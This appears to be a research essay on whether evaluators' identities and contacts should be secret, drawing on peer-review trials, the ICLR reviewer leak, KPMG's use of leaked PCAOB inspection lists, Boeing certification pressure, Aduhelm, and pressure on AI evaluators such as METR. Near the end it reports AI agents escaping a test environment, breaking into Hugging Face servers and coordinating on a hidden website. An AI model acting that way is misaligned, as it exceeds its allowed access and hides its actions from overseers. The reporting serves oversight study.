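In scientific peer review, evaluators can be hidden from the person they judge. An editor sends a paper to a few other scientists, who comment on it and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. At many journals the author reads the comments but never learns who wrote them. Authors have an interest in the verdict, and may one day sit on the panel that decides a reviewer's grant or promotion.

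van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, ran a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). They sent each paper to two reviewers and used random assignment to decide whether the author would learn a reviewer's name. Two editors then rated the reviews. The analysis covered 226 reviews of 113 papers. As ASAPbio, a group that promotes openness in the life sciences, summarises the result, naming had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the recommendations or the time that reviewers took. But reviewers were significantly more likely to decline when asked to let the author know who they were.

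Other journals ran similar trials, and *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results. Some trials revealed reviewers' names to authors, and others only to fellow reviewers. Named reviewers wrote better reviews by 0.14 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random named review would score higher than a random anonymous one about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This small gain fits Gersbach and Hahn's model, in which people work harder when others can see their individual performance.

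The effect on recommendations was larger. Named reviewers' odds of recommending rejection were 0.56 times those of anonymous reviewers. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%. The plausible range is wide, from about 25% to 48%, and the trials differed a good deal. In one trial, at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 30 named reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 51 anonymous ones.

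A lower rejection rate doesn't show that named reviewers judge worse. Anonymous reviewers might be too harsh, for example because they can block a rival's paper without anyone outside the journal finding out. Settling this would require checking which papers deserved rejection, and Bruce and colleagues found no trial that had compared the recommendations with the quality of the published studies. The scales that editors used to rate reviews have a similar weakness, because a review can score well for discussing the methods and giving examples even if it is wrong.

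The trials also lost many participants. In one that used a fabricated paper with deliberate errors, the researchers assigned 360 reviewers but could analyse only 184. Reviewers who refuse to be named to authors can't contribute a signed review, so the results mostly describe people who didn't much mind being named. An agency that made naming compulsory would also have to replace any evaluators who left as a result.

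A second BMJ trial, in 2010, comes closest to the American audit rule. Its reviewers already signed the reports that authors received, and the researchers told some of them that the signed reports might also appear on the journal's website. EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a summary by an association of science editors, reports no important effect on review quality. The prospect of publication may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and made the others take longer. The BMJ still preferred open review, for ethical reasons. In both the audits and this trial, evaluators whose names the interested party already knew did much the same work when the public could learn their names too.

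### Hiding reviewers from one another

Reviewers can also put pressure on each other. At a 2022 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, reviewers discussed each paper online before the final decision. In *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions that either showed or hid the participants' names from one another. Each group had 289 reviewers. Those who couldn't see names wrote 611 posts about 322 papers (roughly 1.9 per paper), and the others wrote 514 posts about 310 papers (roughly 1.7 per paper).

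Rastogi and colleagues conclude that small but significant differences favoured anonymity, and that later computer science conferences have leaned towards it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) explains that the reviewers knew from the start they were in an experiment on anonymity, which may have affected their behaviour. More discussion also isn't necessarily better discussion. Still, the result gives a modest reason to hide panel members from one another as well as from applicants, at least when they can work in writing instead of meeting in one room.

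### Which reviews people choose to sign

Some journals let reviewers decide whether to sign their reviews. Van Sambeek and Lakens (2021), in *Reviewers’ Decision to Sign Reviews is Related to Their Recommendation*, collected about 16,000 reviews from two publishers that offer this choice. In the Royal Society's open journals, where they could see each reviewer's own recommendation, 1,547 reviewers had signed and 2,639 had not.

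| Recommendation | Signed reviews | Unsigned reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 11% | 7% |
| Minor revisions | 62% | 46% |
| Major revisions | 25% | 37% |
| Reject | 2% | 10% |

The journals release reviews only for papers they eventually publish, so the sample contains few rejections. Even so, reviewers who did not sign their reviews recommended rejection five times as often as those who did. The pattern was similar at PeerJ, the other publisher, across every field it covers, although van Sambeek and Lakens had to use the editor's decision there instead of the reviewer's recommendation.

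Fox (2021), in *Which peer reviewers voluntarily reveal their identity to authors?*, found much the same at the journal *Functional Ecology*. Only 5.6% of reviewers signed, in a sample of more than 4,000 reports, according to The Scientist. They gave scores that averaged nearly half a point higher on a scale of 1 to 4, according to Times Higher Education's *Identifying reviewers weakens peer review, study suggests*. Signed reviews were also longer and suggested more references.

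These studies can't show whether reviewers hide their names when they dislike a paper or whether people who always sign are kinder in general. The randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who stays anonymous, and they suggest that being named does make reviewers at least somewhat more lenient. Under either explanation, a voluntary rule also means that most of the names the public sees belong to reviewers who liked the work, so the public learns least about who gave the harsh verdicts that an author is most likely to dispute.

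### Is the fear of retaliation justified?

Many scientists expect problems if authors learn who reviewed their papers. In Ross-Hellauer, Deppe and Schmidt's *Survey on open peer review*, 67% of respondents thought that people would be less willing to review for a journal that revealed their names, and 74% wanted reviewers to have the choice. Van Sambeek and Lakens add that almost two thirds expected milder criticism. Still, more respondents agreed than disagreed that naming reviewers would improve the quality of reviews (44% against 35%) and be fairer to authors (44% against 30%).

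People who award grants have similar worries. For *Multistakeholder Perspectives on Current Attitudes Toward (Un)masking Reviewers’ Identity*, Qussini, Anami and Dierickx interviewed 23 reviewers, applicants and peer-review experts, recruited through funding agencies in Belgium and Qatar. A main theme was the wish for a more transparent process that still kept reviewers anonymous. Most software engineers in a smaller survey, described in *The academic impact of Open Science*, said they would write blander and more cautious reviews under their own names.

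Surveys and interviews record what people fear, but an accidental leak in November 2025 showed what some outsiders did once they had reviewers' names. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews but keeps the reviewers anonymous. A flaw in the software it shared with other conferences exposed their identities, and someone copied and circulated the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of all submissions. According to ICLR, people who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. One person posted public comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers.

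The organisers froze the discussions and restored every review to its state before the discussion period, because the flaw might have existed since then. They also gave each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, so that anyone with the leaked list would no longer know whom to approach. ICLR later wrote in its retrospective that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. It banned members who had taken part and rejected their papers. Decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

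The reports of threats and bribes came right after the leak, which is unusually direct evidence that hiding names had prevented some pressure. But ICLR didn't publish how many reviewers received threats or how many gave in, and restoring the old scores removed most of the evidence of the pressure's effect. A leak also differs from a policy of naming reviewers, because reviewers who had expected anonymity hadn't prepared for contact from strangers, and a conference that named its reviewers from the start could have set rules for such contact.

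The same flaw did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that nearly all reviews were already final, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones.

Publishing reviews without the reviewers' names, as ICLR usually does, may also capture some of the benefit of openness. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used AI to compare ICLR's 2023 reviews with those from the 2022 edition of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. ICLR's were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete. The two conferences differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers take more care when strangers will read their reasoning, even if their names are withheld.

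### Which evaluators resemble auditors, and which resemble peer reviewers?

The audit studies apply to evaluators whom the client hires and meets, such as the auditors AI developers must hire under the Illinois act. Publishing these auditors' names doesn't reduce their protection from the developer, which already knows who they are, but the American results suggest that the names alone may not improve their work much at first. Investors reacted to a partner's name when they could connect it with a restatement. The names of AI auditors will probably matter more if the public also finds out when an auditor has passed something it shouldn't have.

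American accountants already faced inspectors and lawsuits when the PCAOB began to publish their names. Naming might have a larger effect on AI auditors, because public attention might add more in a young profession with less oversight. But in Lee and Levine's model, whether naming improves audits at all depends on the level of outside oversight, so the American results may not carry over to AI auditors.

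FDA officials who sign refusal letters are closer to auditors than to peer reviewers, because the company presumably knows who they are. But they don't depend on the company for their next contract, as auditors do, and they can't turn down an assignment as easily as peer reviewers can. Neither set of studies is much evidence of how these officials would respond to publicity.

The peer-review trials apply to part-time experts who judge people in their own field and can refuse the job, such as grant panel members and the scientists who advise EFSA. An agency that tells applicants who reviewed them should expect some experts to leave and the rest to reject somewhat less often. China's share-listing reviewers were also mostly part-time while their names were secret, but their decisions were worth far more money. An author can rarely offer a reviewer 300,000 yuan, so the trials probably understate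 the pressure on a reviewer when a company's listing depends on the vote.

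## Does secrecy prevent pressure or only delay its discovery?

The more money depends on a verdict, the more reason evaluators have to want their names kept secret, and the more reason lobbyists have to discover them. Supporters of secrecy argue that lobbyists can't bribe or threaten someone they can't find, and that even imperfect secrecy forces them to take more risks. Critics answer that a determined lobbyist will get the name anyway, from a clerk, a former colleague or a middleman, and that secrecy then protects the lobbyist because nobody else knows which evaluators to watch.

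If there is no record of pressure, secrecy may have prevented it, or it may have happened without anyone discovering it. Most cases that reach a court or an official inquiry involve a safeguard that failed, so they can't show how often secrecy works, but they can show how people get hold of a secret, who eventually notices and how long that takes.

### How KPMG got the inspectors' list

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, evaluates large accounting firms by inspecting a sample of each firm's audits. It keeps secret which audits it will inspect, and how it chooses them, until it notifies the firm. A firm that knew earlier could tidy up those files and neglect the rest.

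KPMG badly wanted better results after the PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits examined, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement in which the firm admitted the facts, describes how KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits that it planned to inspect that year. Senior partners questioned him about the inspections over lunch on his first day at KPMG. According to Sweet, one of them told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. He handed over the list within days.

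By then KPMG had locked almost all of the 2015 files, so its partners could use the list only to prepare for the inspectors' questions. The next year they got names at a more useful time. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. Holder had sent Sweet confidential material herself when she was still at the PCAOB and hoping for a job at KPMG.

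KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but its staff could still edit the files for 45 days afterwards. They reviewed the files of seven banks and proposed changes. A partner hid the purpose by telling colleagues that this was part of a routine review of 35 banks. In that year's inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize KPMG's checks of banks' general allowances for bad loans, although those checks had been a weak point for years. It singled out two of the bank audits as so good that it wanted to learn from them.

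In February 2017 Wada passed on what seemed to be the final list of that year's inspections, covering 47 audits, many of which KPMG could still improve. Sweet warned one partner that an inspection was coming, and the partner began to suspect that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. Even then, the leak nearly went unreported. According to JD Supra, a senior supervisor called Marcello had twice learned of it and done nothing, and he went to the firm's lawyers only when colleagues said they would if he didn't.

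The leak had lasted about 21 months without the PCAOB noticing. The case supports both sides of the argument. The PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits to replace those that KPMG had known about, and found deficiencies in the auditing of bad-loan allowances in six of them. These were different banks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that secrecy was useful because surprise inspections caught problems that KPMG could hide when it had warning.

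But once KPMG had the list, the inspectors were misled because they believed it was still secret. They praised the firm for a sudden improvement that they would presumably have distrusted if they had known about the leak. The three people who leaked the list had access to it through their work, and KPMG gave jobs to two of them. The Chinese official who sold the names of listing-committee members also had access to them through work.

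The punishment for the leak came slowly, and part of it was later undone. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in June 2019, a penalty that also covered cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A jury convicted Wada and a KPMG executive of wire fraud the same year, but in December 2023 an appeals court sent their cases back for dismissal. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that prosecutors had conceded they hadn't proved that the inspection plans counted as "property", which the fraud law requires. A judge also threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, including Sweet and Holder, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. The convictions failed because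 the criminal law gave a regulator's secrets less protection than prosecutors had assumed, not because anyone had shown that the leak didn't happen.

### What Boeing's engineers told their employer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, some engineers judge on the FAA's behalf whether an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing pays these engineers and knows who they are.

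In November 2016, when it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. More than 520 took part, and 39% of respondents, about 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure, four fifths of them more than once, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The committee's leaders wrote in a separate letter that 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

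The public learned of the survey almost three years later. A whistleblower gave it to the committee, and Business Insider covered it in October 2019, shortly before a hearing on the 737 MAX. By then two of the airliners had crashed, killing 346 people. The survey can't show that pressure on certifying staff caused the crashes, although Claims Journal (2020) quotes lawmakers who concluded that problems with the delegation programme "played key contributing roles".

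The survey recorded what employees perceived, and some of the causes they named were ordinary ones, such as heavy workloads and tight schedules. Others mentioned the confusion of acting for the FAA and for Boeing at once. None of these causes depended on a lobbyist finding out who the employees were. At the hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but that is reassuring only if they also felt safe reporting it.

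Boeing had taken some notice of the results. In slides that the House Transportation Committee (2020) printed in the hearing record, it promised a better definition of undue pressure and a system that would let anyone submit a concern. The slides also mention interviews by the FAA, so the regulator probably knew something about the problem. But the slides were labeled "Boeing proprietary", and passengers and airlines knew nothing. Publishing the names of all 520 respondents in 2016 wouldn't have helped passengers or airlines, because a list of engineers doesn't show that anyone is pressuring them.

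In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over conduct at Boeing's South Carolina plant. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the FAA alleged that managers had harassed staff to make them inspect aircraft faster, threatened to replace them, and refused to interview a well-qualified manager for a promotion because that manager had reported undue pressure. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle. American Machinist noted that in both cases behind the proposed penalties, the FAA found that the staff had still done their duty before issuing certificates. Pressure therefore doesn't always change the verdict, so a regulator that checks only verdicts will miss some of the pressure.

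### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section, reproduced in Justia's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA, and sets civil penalties for offenders. FindLaw's copy of the section defines interference to include "blatant or egregious" conduct such as threats and harassment. The definition also includes assigning these employees duties that conflict with their certification work, which was one of the complaints in Boeing's survey.

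According to PolicyRisk's summary, the law also requires the employees to report interference promptly. This could shorten the delay in discovering pressure, because an engineer who would otherwise keep quiet out of loyalty or fear has a legal reason to speak and can tell an angry manager that the law required it.

Pressure continued anyway. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). In one of them, a certifying employee had determined that a 737 MAX didn't meet the standards, and a Boeing colleague pressed the employee to sign it off anyway so that the company could deliver it on time. The FAA announced this at least a year and a half after it happened. That is quicker than the three years for the 2016 survey, but still a long delay when people were flying in the meantime.

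An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA drew on seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. Certifying staff told the panel they doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then changed who managed these staff. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking", as The Air Current quotes it. Keeping the staff's names secret was not an option, because an employer has to know whose salary it is setting.

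### What surveys of government scientists can show

Some government reviewers also report interference, although they don't depend on the applicant for their pay. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, surveyed 5,918 scientists at the FDA, and 997 (17%) replied. Of those, 18.4% said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions in an agency document. The following year the group surveyed about 5,500 scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Of the 1,586 who replied (29%), 889 reported at least one instance of political interference in the previous five years.

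Such low response rates make the percentages unreliable. Scientists with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and frightened ones less likely. Even if nobody who stayed silent had anything to report, the figures would fall to about 3% at the FDA (roughly 180 people) and 16% at the Environmental Protection Agency (roughly 900 people).

The surveys also can't show how much of the pressure came from companies. Much of it may have come from the scientists' own superiors or from political appointees, who might have been acting on a company's complaint or on their own views. Still, an anonymous survey can reveal that pressure exists without exposing anyone who felt it, unless the organisation that runs the survey can keep the results secret, as Boeing did.

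### The Aduhelm contacts that nobody wrote down

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment, because an independent analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later Biogen's head of research discussed the data with the director of the FDA's neuroscience office at a conference. In June the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the results together. The FDA approved the drug two years later, although its own statisticians had raised concerns and none of its outside advisers had voted to recommend a standard approval.

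*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. Staff investigated for 18 months and read more than 500,000 pages of documents, but found no official record of 66 of the calls and emails. Nobody, including the FDA, knows the true number of contacts. Biogen kept the notes of the joint working meetings and emailed them to the FDA, which didn't archive all of them.

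The company knew which officials it was dealing with, and nobody had tried to hide them. Outsiders could not see how often the two sides were talking. The consumer group Public Citizen complained about the relationship in December 2020, and the FDA began an internal review. The news site STAT described a "back channel" the following June. The House committees published their count of the contacts in December 2022, more than three years after the joint work began.

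People disagree about whether this was improper pressure. The committees reported no bribes or threats. The FDA's internal review found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. The agency told Fortune (2022) that interacting frequently with companies was its job. That is a fair point, since a reviewer who never speaks to the applicant may misread the data.

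The briefing document for the outside advisers is harder to defend. The FDA normally writes its own, separately from the company's, but this time the two wrote one together. The FDA also drafted a paragraph and asked Biogen to move it into the company's section, where an adviser would have taken it for Biogen's view. The internal review concluded that a joint document was the wrong choice because offices within the FDA disagreed about the drug.

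With a full record of the contacts, a superior or a journalist could have seen dozens listed by the autumn of 2019 and asked about them before the drug was approved, when the answer might still have affected the decision. The record would not have settled whether the drug worked.

### What a delay is worth to the company

A late penalty deters less than an early one, and the difference can be large. Suppose a company would gain 100 by pressuring a reviewer, with a 30% chance of being found out and penalized 400. The expected penalty is 120, so a company that cares only about money leaves the reviewer alone. But if discovery takes ten years and money earns 5% a year, that 120 is worth only about 74 today. This is less than the gain of 100, so the company now expects to profit from pressuring the reviewer.

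With these numbers, deterrence fails once the delay exceeds about 3.7 years. KPMG agreed to its penalty about four years after Sweet's first day, and a delay of that length would reduce 120 to about 98. To make up for a ten-year delay, the penalty would have to rise from 400 to more than 543. Executives may discount the future more steeply than this, since many of them will have left the company within ten years.

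Secrecy delays the discovery of pressure, but it also makes the reviewer harder to reach in the first place. Suppose that when names are hidden, a lobbyist who has no inside help has a 20% chance of reaching the right person, and that secrecy is why discovery takes ten years. The chance of eventual discovery stays at 30%, even for attempts that fail.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected penalty in today's money | Worth trying? |
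|---|---|---|---|
| Names public, prompt discovery | 100 | 120 | No |
| Names secret, no inside help | 20 | 74 | No |
| Names secret, but an insider has leaked them | 100 | 74 | Yes |

In this example secrecy only does harm, because it isn't needed to stop the ordinary lobbyist and it makes the offence profitable for one with an insider's help. If the gain is 150, however, the lobbyist goes ahead when names are public, while secrecy still stops anyone without inside help, whose expected gain is only 30. Secrecy is therefore most useful where the gain is too large for the available penalties to deter lobbyists, provided that few of them can get the names. Secrecy may also lower the 30% chance of discovery, since outsiders have less information, and that would strengthen the critics' case.

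The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. A fine ten years later doesn't help a patient who took an ineffective drug or a shareholder who relied on a bad audit.

### Publishing later, on a fixed date

Delayed disclosure is meant to satisfy both sides, since the fixed date limits how long a reviewer's favouritism can stay hidden. In the example above, if publication came a year after the decision and discovery followed immediately, the expected penalty would be about 114, which is still enough to deter.

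How long an agency should wait before publishing depends on the kind of information. Even if it publishes votes late, a patient briber can still check how a reviewer voted, and publishing names late still exposes reviewers to retaliation. A record of contacts tells a briber almost nothing new, because the briber took part in them, so the agency can publish it as soon as it decides the case.

The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in particular audits, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids it to publish criticisms of a firm's system of quality control for 12 months. The criticisms stay secret permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within that time; otherwise, the PCAOB can publish them.

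An audit firm can keep its problems from being published by fixing them within a year, which gives it a strong reason to improve. That reason is arguably stronger than a fixed publication date would provide, because fixing the problems would not spare the firm embarrassment if they were going to be published anyway. But investors who rely on the firm's audits during that year don't know about the problems, and they never find out if the firm fixes them in time. The rule also gives the firm a reason to lobby the PCAOB in private, because the PCAOB decides whether the fixes are good enough.

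A disclosure date that nobody can move is safer in this respect. The FDA had no such date for its refusal letters, and it stopped posting them within days of a company's petition. Evaluators also need to know the date before they start, and EFSA's experts did not know it.

### Hiding the name and recording the contact

Much of the argument about secrecy fails to separate keeping reviewers' identities secret from keeping contacts with them secret. An agency can withhold the name of a product's reviewer and still record every approach that the applicant makes. The log could give the date, the case, who started the conversation and what it was about, with a code number in place of the reviewer's name. A court or an inspector general could hold the key to the codes.

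If the rules require staff to record every contact about a pending case, an unrecorded dinner is an offence in itself. No one will log a bribe, but investigators would need to prove only that the dinner took place, not what anyone promised there. That is much easier, and they can do it long before any money changes hands.

The Aduhelm case shows how such a log can go wrong. FDA guidance required staff to record "substantive" calls with companies but didn't define the word, so each official had to decide which calls counted. A rule that covers all contact about a pending application leaves less room for convenient judgements. The agency should also keep the log itself instead of relying on the company's notes. The House committees recommended that the FDA document every substantive interaction. In August 2022 the agency was still implementing similar advice from its own reviewers. That December,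 according to Good Morning America, it told ABC News that it had started to make changes.

The committees' staff also asked the FDA and Biogen for separate lists of their contacts and compared the two, a simple method that any agency could copy. A meeting that appears on only one list is worth asking about. If applicants had to submit such a list under penalty of perjury before each decision, a company and a friendly official would both have to lie to hide a meeting, and each would depend on the other to keep lying.

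A log of this kind wouldn't have worked at Boeing, where certifying engineers talk to their colleagues all day. An anonymous survey suits Boeing better, as long as the regulator runs it and publishes the results on a set date. Boeing surveyed its staff again in May 2024. The public again learned about the survey through Congress, when Senate staff released a memo before a hearing, as Gulf News reported.

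## How does pressure reach the people who evaluate AI systems?

Boeing knew which of its engineers certified aircraft because it employed them. Developers of the most advanced AI don't employ the outside organisations that test their models, but they decide which organisations get access and for how long, and sometimes what the testers may publish.

### A few dozen organisations

Most evaluators give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. Some test what it can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying, or examine the developer's safety procedures.

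The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Redwood Research works on similar risks, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research and Transluce also look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Commercial evaluators include Vals AI, a startup, and Accenture, a large consultancy. Governments also run tests, notably through Britain's AI Security Institute. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

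Most organizations that evaluate AI systems are tiny. METR had 20 employees in 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An estimate in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* puts the combined workforce of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at more than 11,000. The estimate is rough, since it comes from LinkedIn profiles and other public data. But even if the true number were half that, these four developers would have at least 110 employees for each one at METR.

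METR has more money than it used to. It announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because commitments are promises rather than money received.

METR states on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI companies' employees. The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. It relies on this access for its research as well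 as its evaluations, so a company that withdrew it would disrupt much more than a single test.

Other evaluators are funded differently. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August. Epoch AI, which measures the progress of AI models, is funded mostly by grants and donations but also receives money from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

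### Less time and a narrower scope

A developer can limit what evaluators find by giving them less time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

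Developers that give evaluators short deadlines are probably in a hurry to release their models, not trying to hide anything. But a developer that wanted to hide a problem could set the same deadline, and a small nonprofit could do little except complain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

A developer can also decide which events an evaluator may investigate. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR (2026) reports that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during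 training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problems. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July.

Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. In a letter, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), US senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had given the investigators any data about this, and why it had provided data for only a limited period. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash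 investigation in this way.

A narrow scope doesn't put pressure on anyone's judgement. The three investigators could be honest about what they saw and still miss whatever lay outside the scope. Their names were on the report, but OpenAI could have set the same limits for anonymous investigators.

A developer could also decide not to invite an evaluator back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with unreleased models and receives free computing power.

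No leading developer is publicly known to have cut off an evaluator over a bad report. In March 2026 METR published several new weaknesses that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and Anthropic still gave METR more access that October. But if evaluators soften their reports for fear of losing access, companies have nothing to punish, and the public sees only a good working relationship.

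### Who decides what goes into the report

In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work for developers as a pilot and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. Some later agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

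METR got better terms for that 2026 report, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. The companies saw a draft a week early but had no right to approve the published version. But each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave the study silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.

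A company that quietly leaves a study can make the whole industry look safer. Suppose four of the five companies in a study have two serious weaknesses each, and the fifth has twelve. If the fifth leaves, the average number of weaknesses per company falls from four to two, and readers don't know that a company is missing. There is no sign that a company left METR's pilot, but the public would not have known if one had.

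METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might have cut those claims anyway. Still, this is unusually direct evidence of pressure on an AI evaluator, because it comes from the evaluator. METR mentions no threat or bribe, but it knew that it would need the companies again.

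Evaluators also promise to keep developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss the model by codename. This protects the developer's plans from leaks, including by other METR staff, but it doesn't hide the evaluators from the developer.

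### Former colleagues and future employers

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI, left in 2022 and founded METR. She told Time that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so having worked at a company doesn't always make an evaluator friendly to it. Tom Cunningham, an economist, also came to METR from OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

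Moves from evaluators to AI companies are more worrying than moves the other way, because the hope of a later job can make evaluators lenient even if nobody offers them one. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have changed a finding to get a job, but the temptation may be large. Barnes writes that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit.

Pressure can also reach evaluators through social ties. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. An evaluator that excluded everyone with such ties might have few qualified people left.

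Former employees may also own shares in the developer. An evaluator who holds shares worth $2 million and expects a damning report to lower the price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 by publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's rule on donations, as worded on its website, covers the companies' employees but doesn't mention former employees who have kept their shares. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which shares influenced an AI evaluation. The temptation may grow if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market, because their former employees could then sell their shares more easily.

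### Lobbying over the rules

A company that can influence how much auditors can see has less need to influence the auditors themselves. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and for independent tests of powerful models before release. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies also seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

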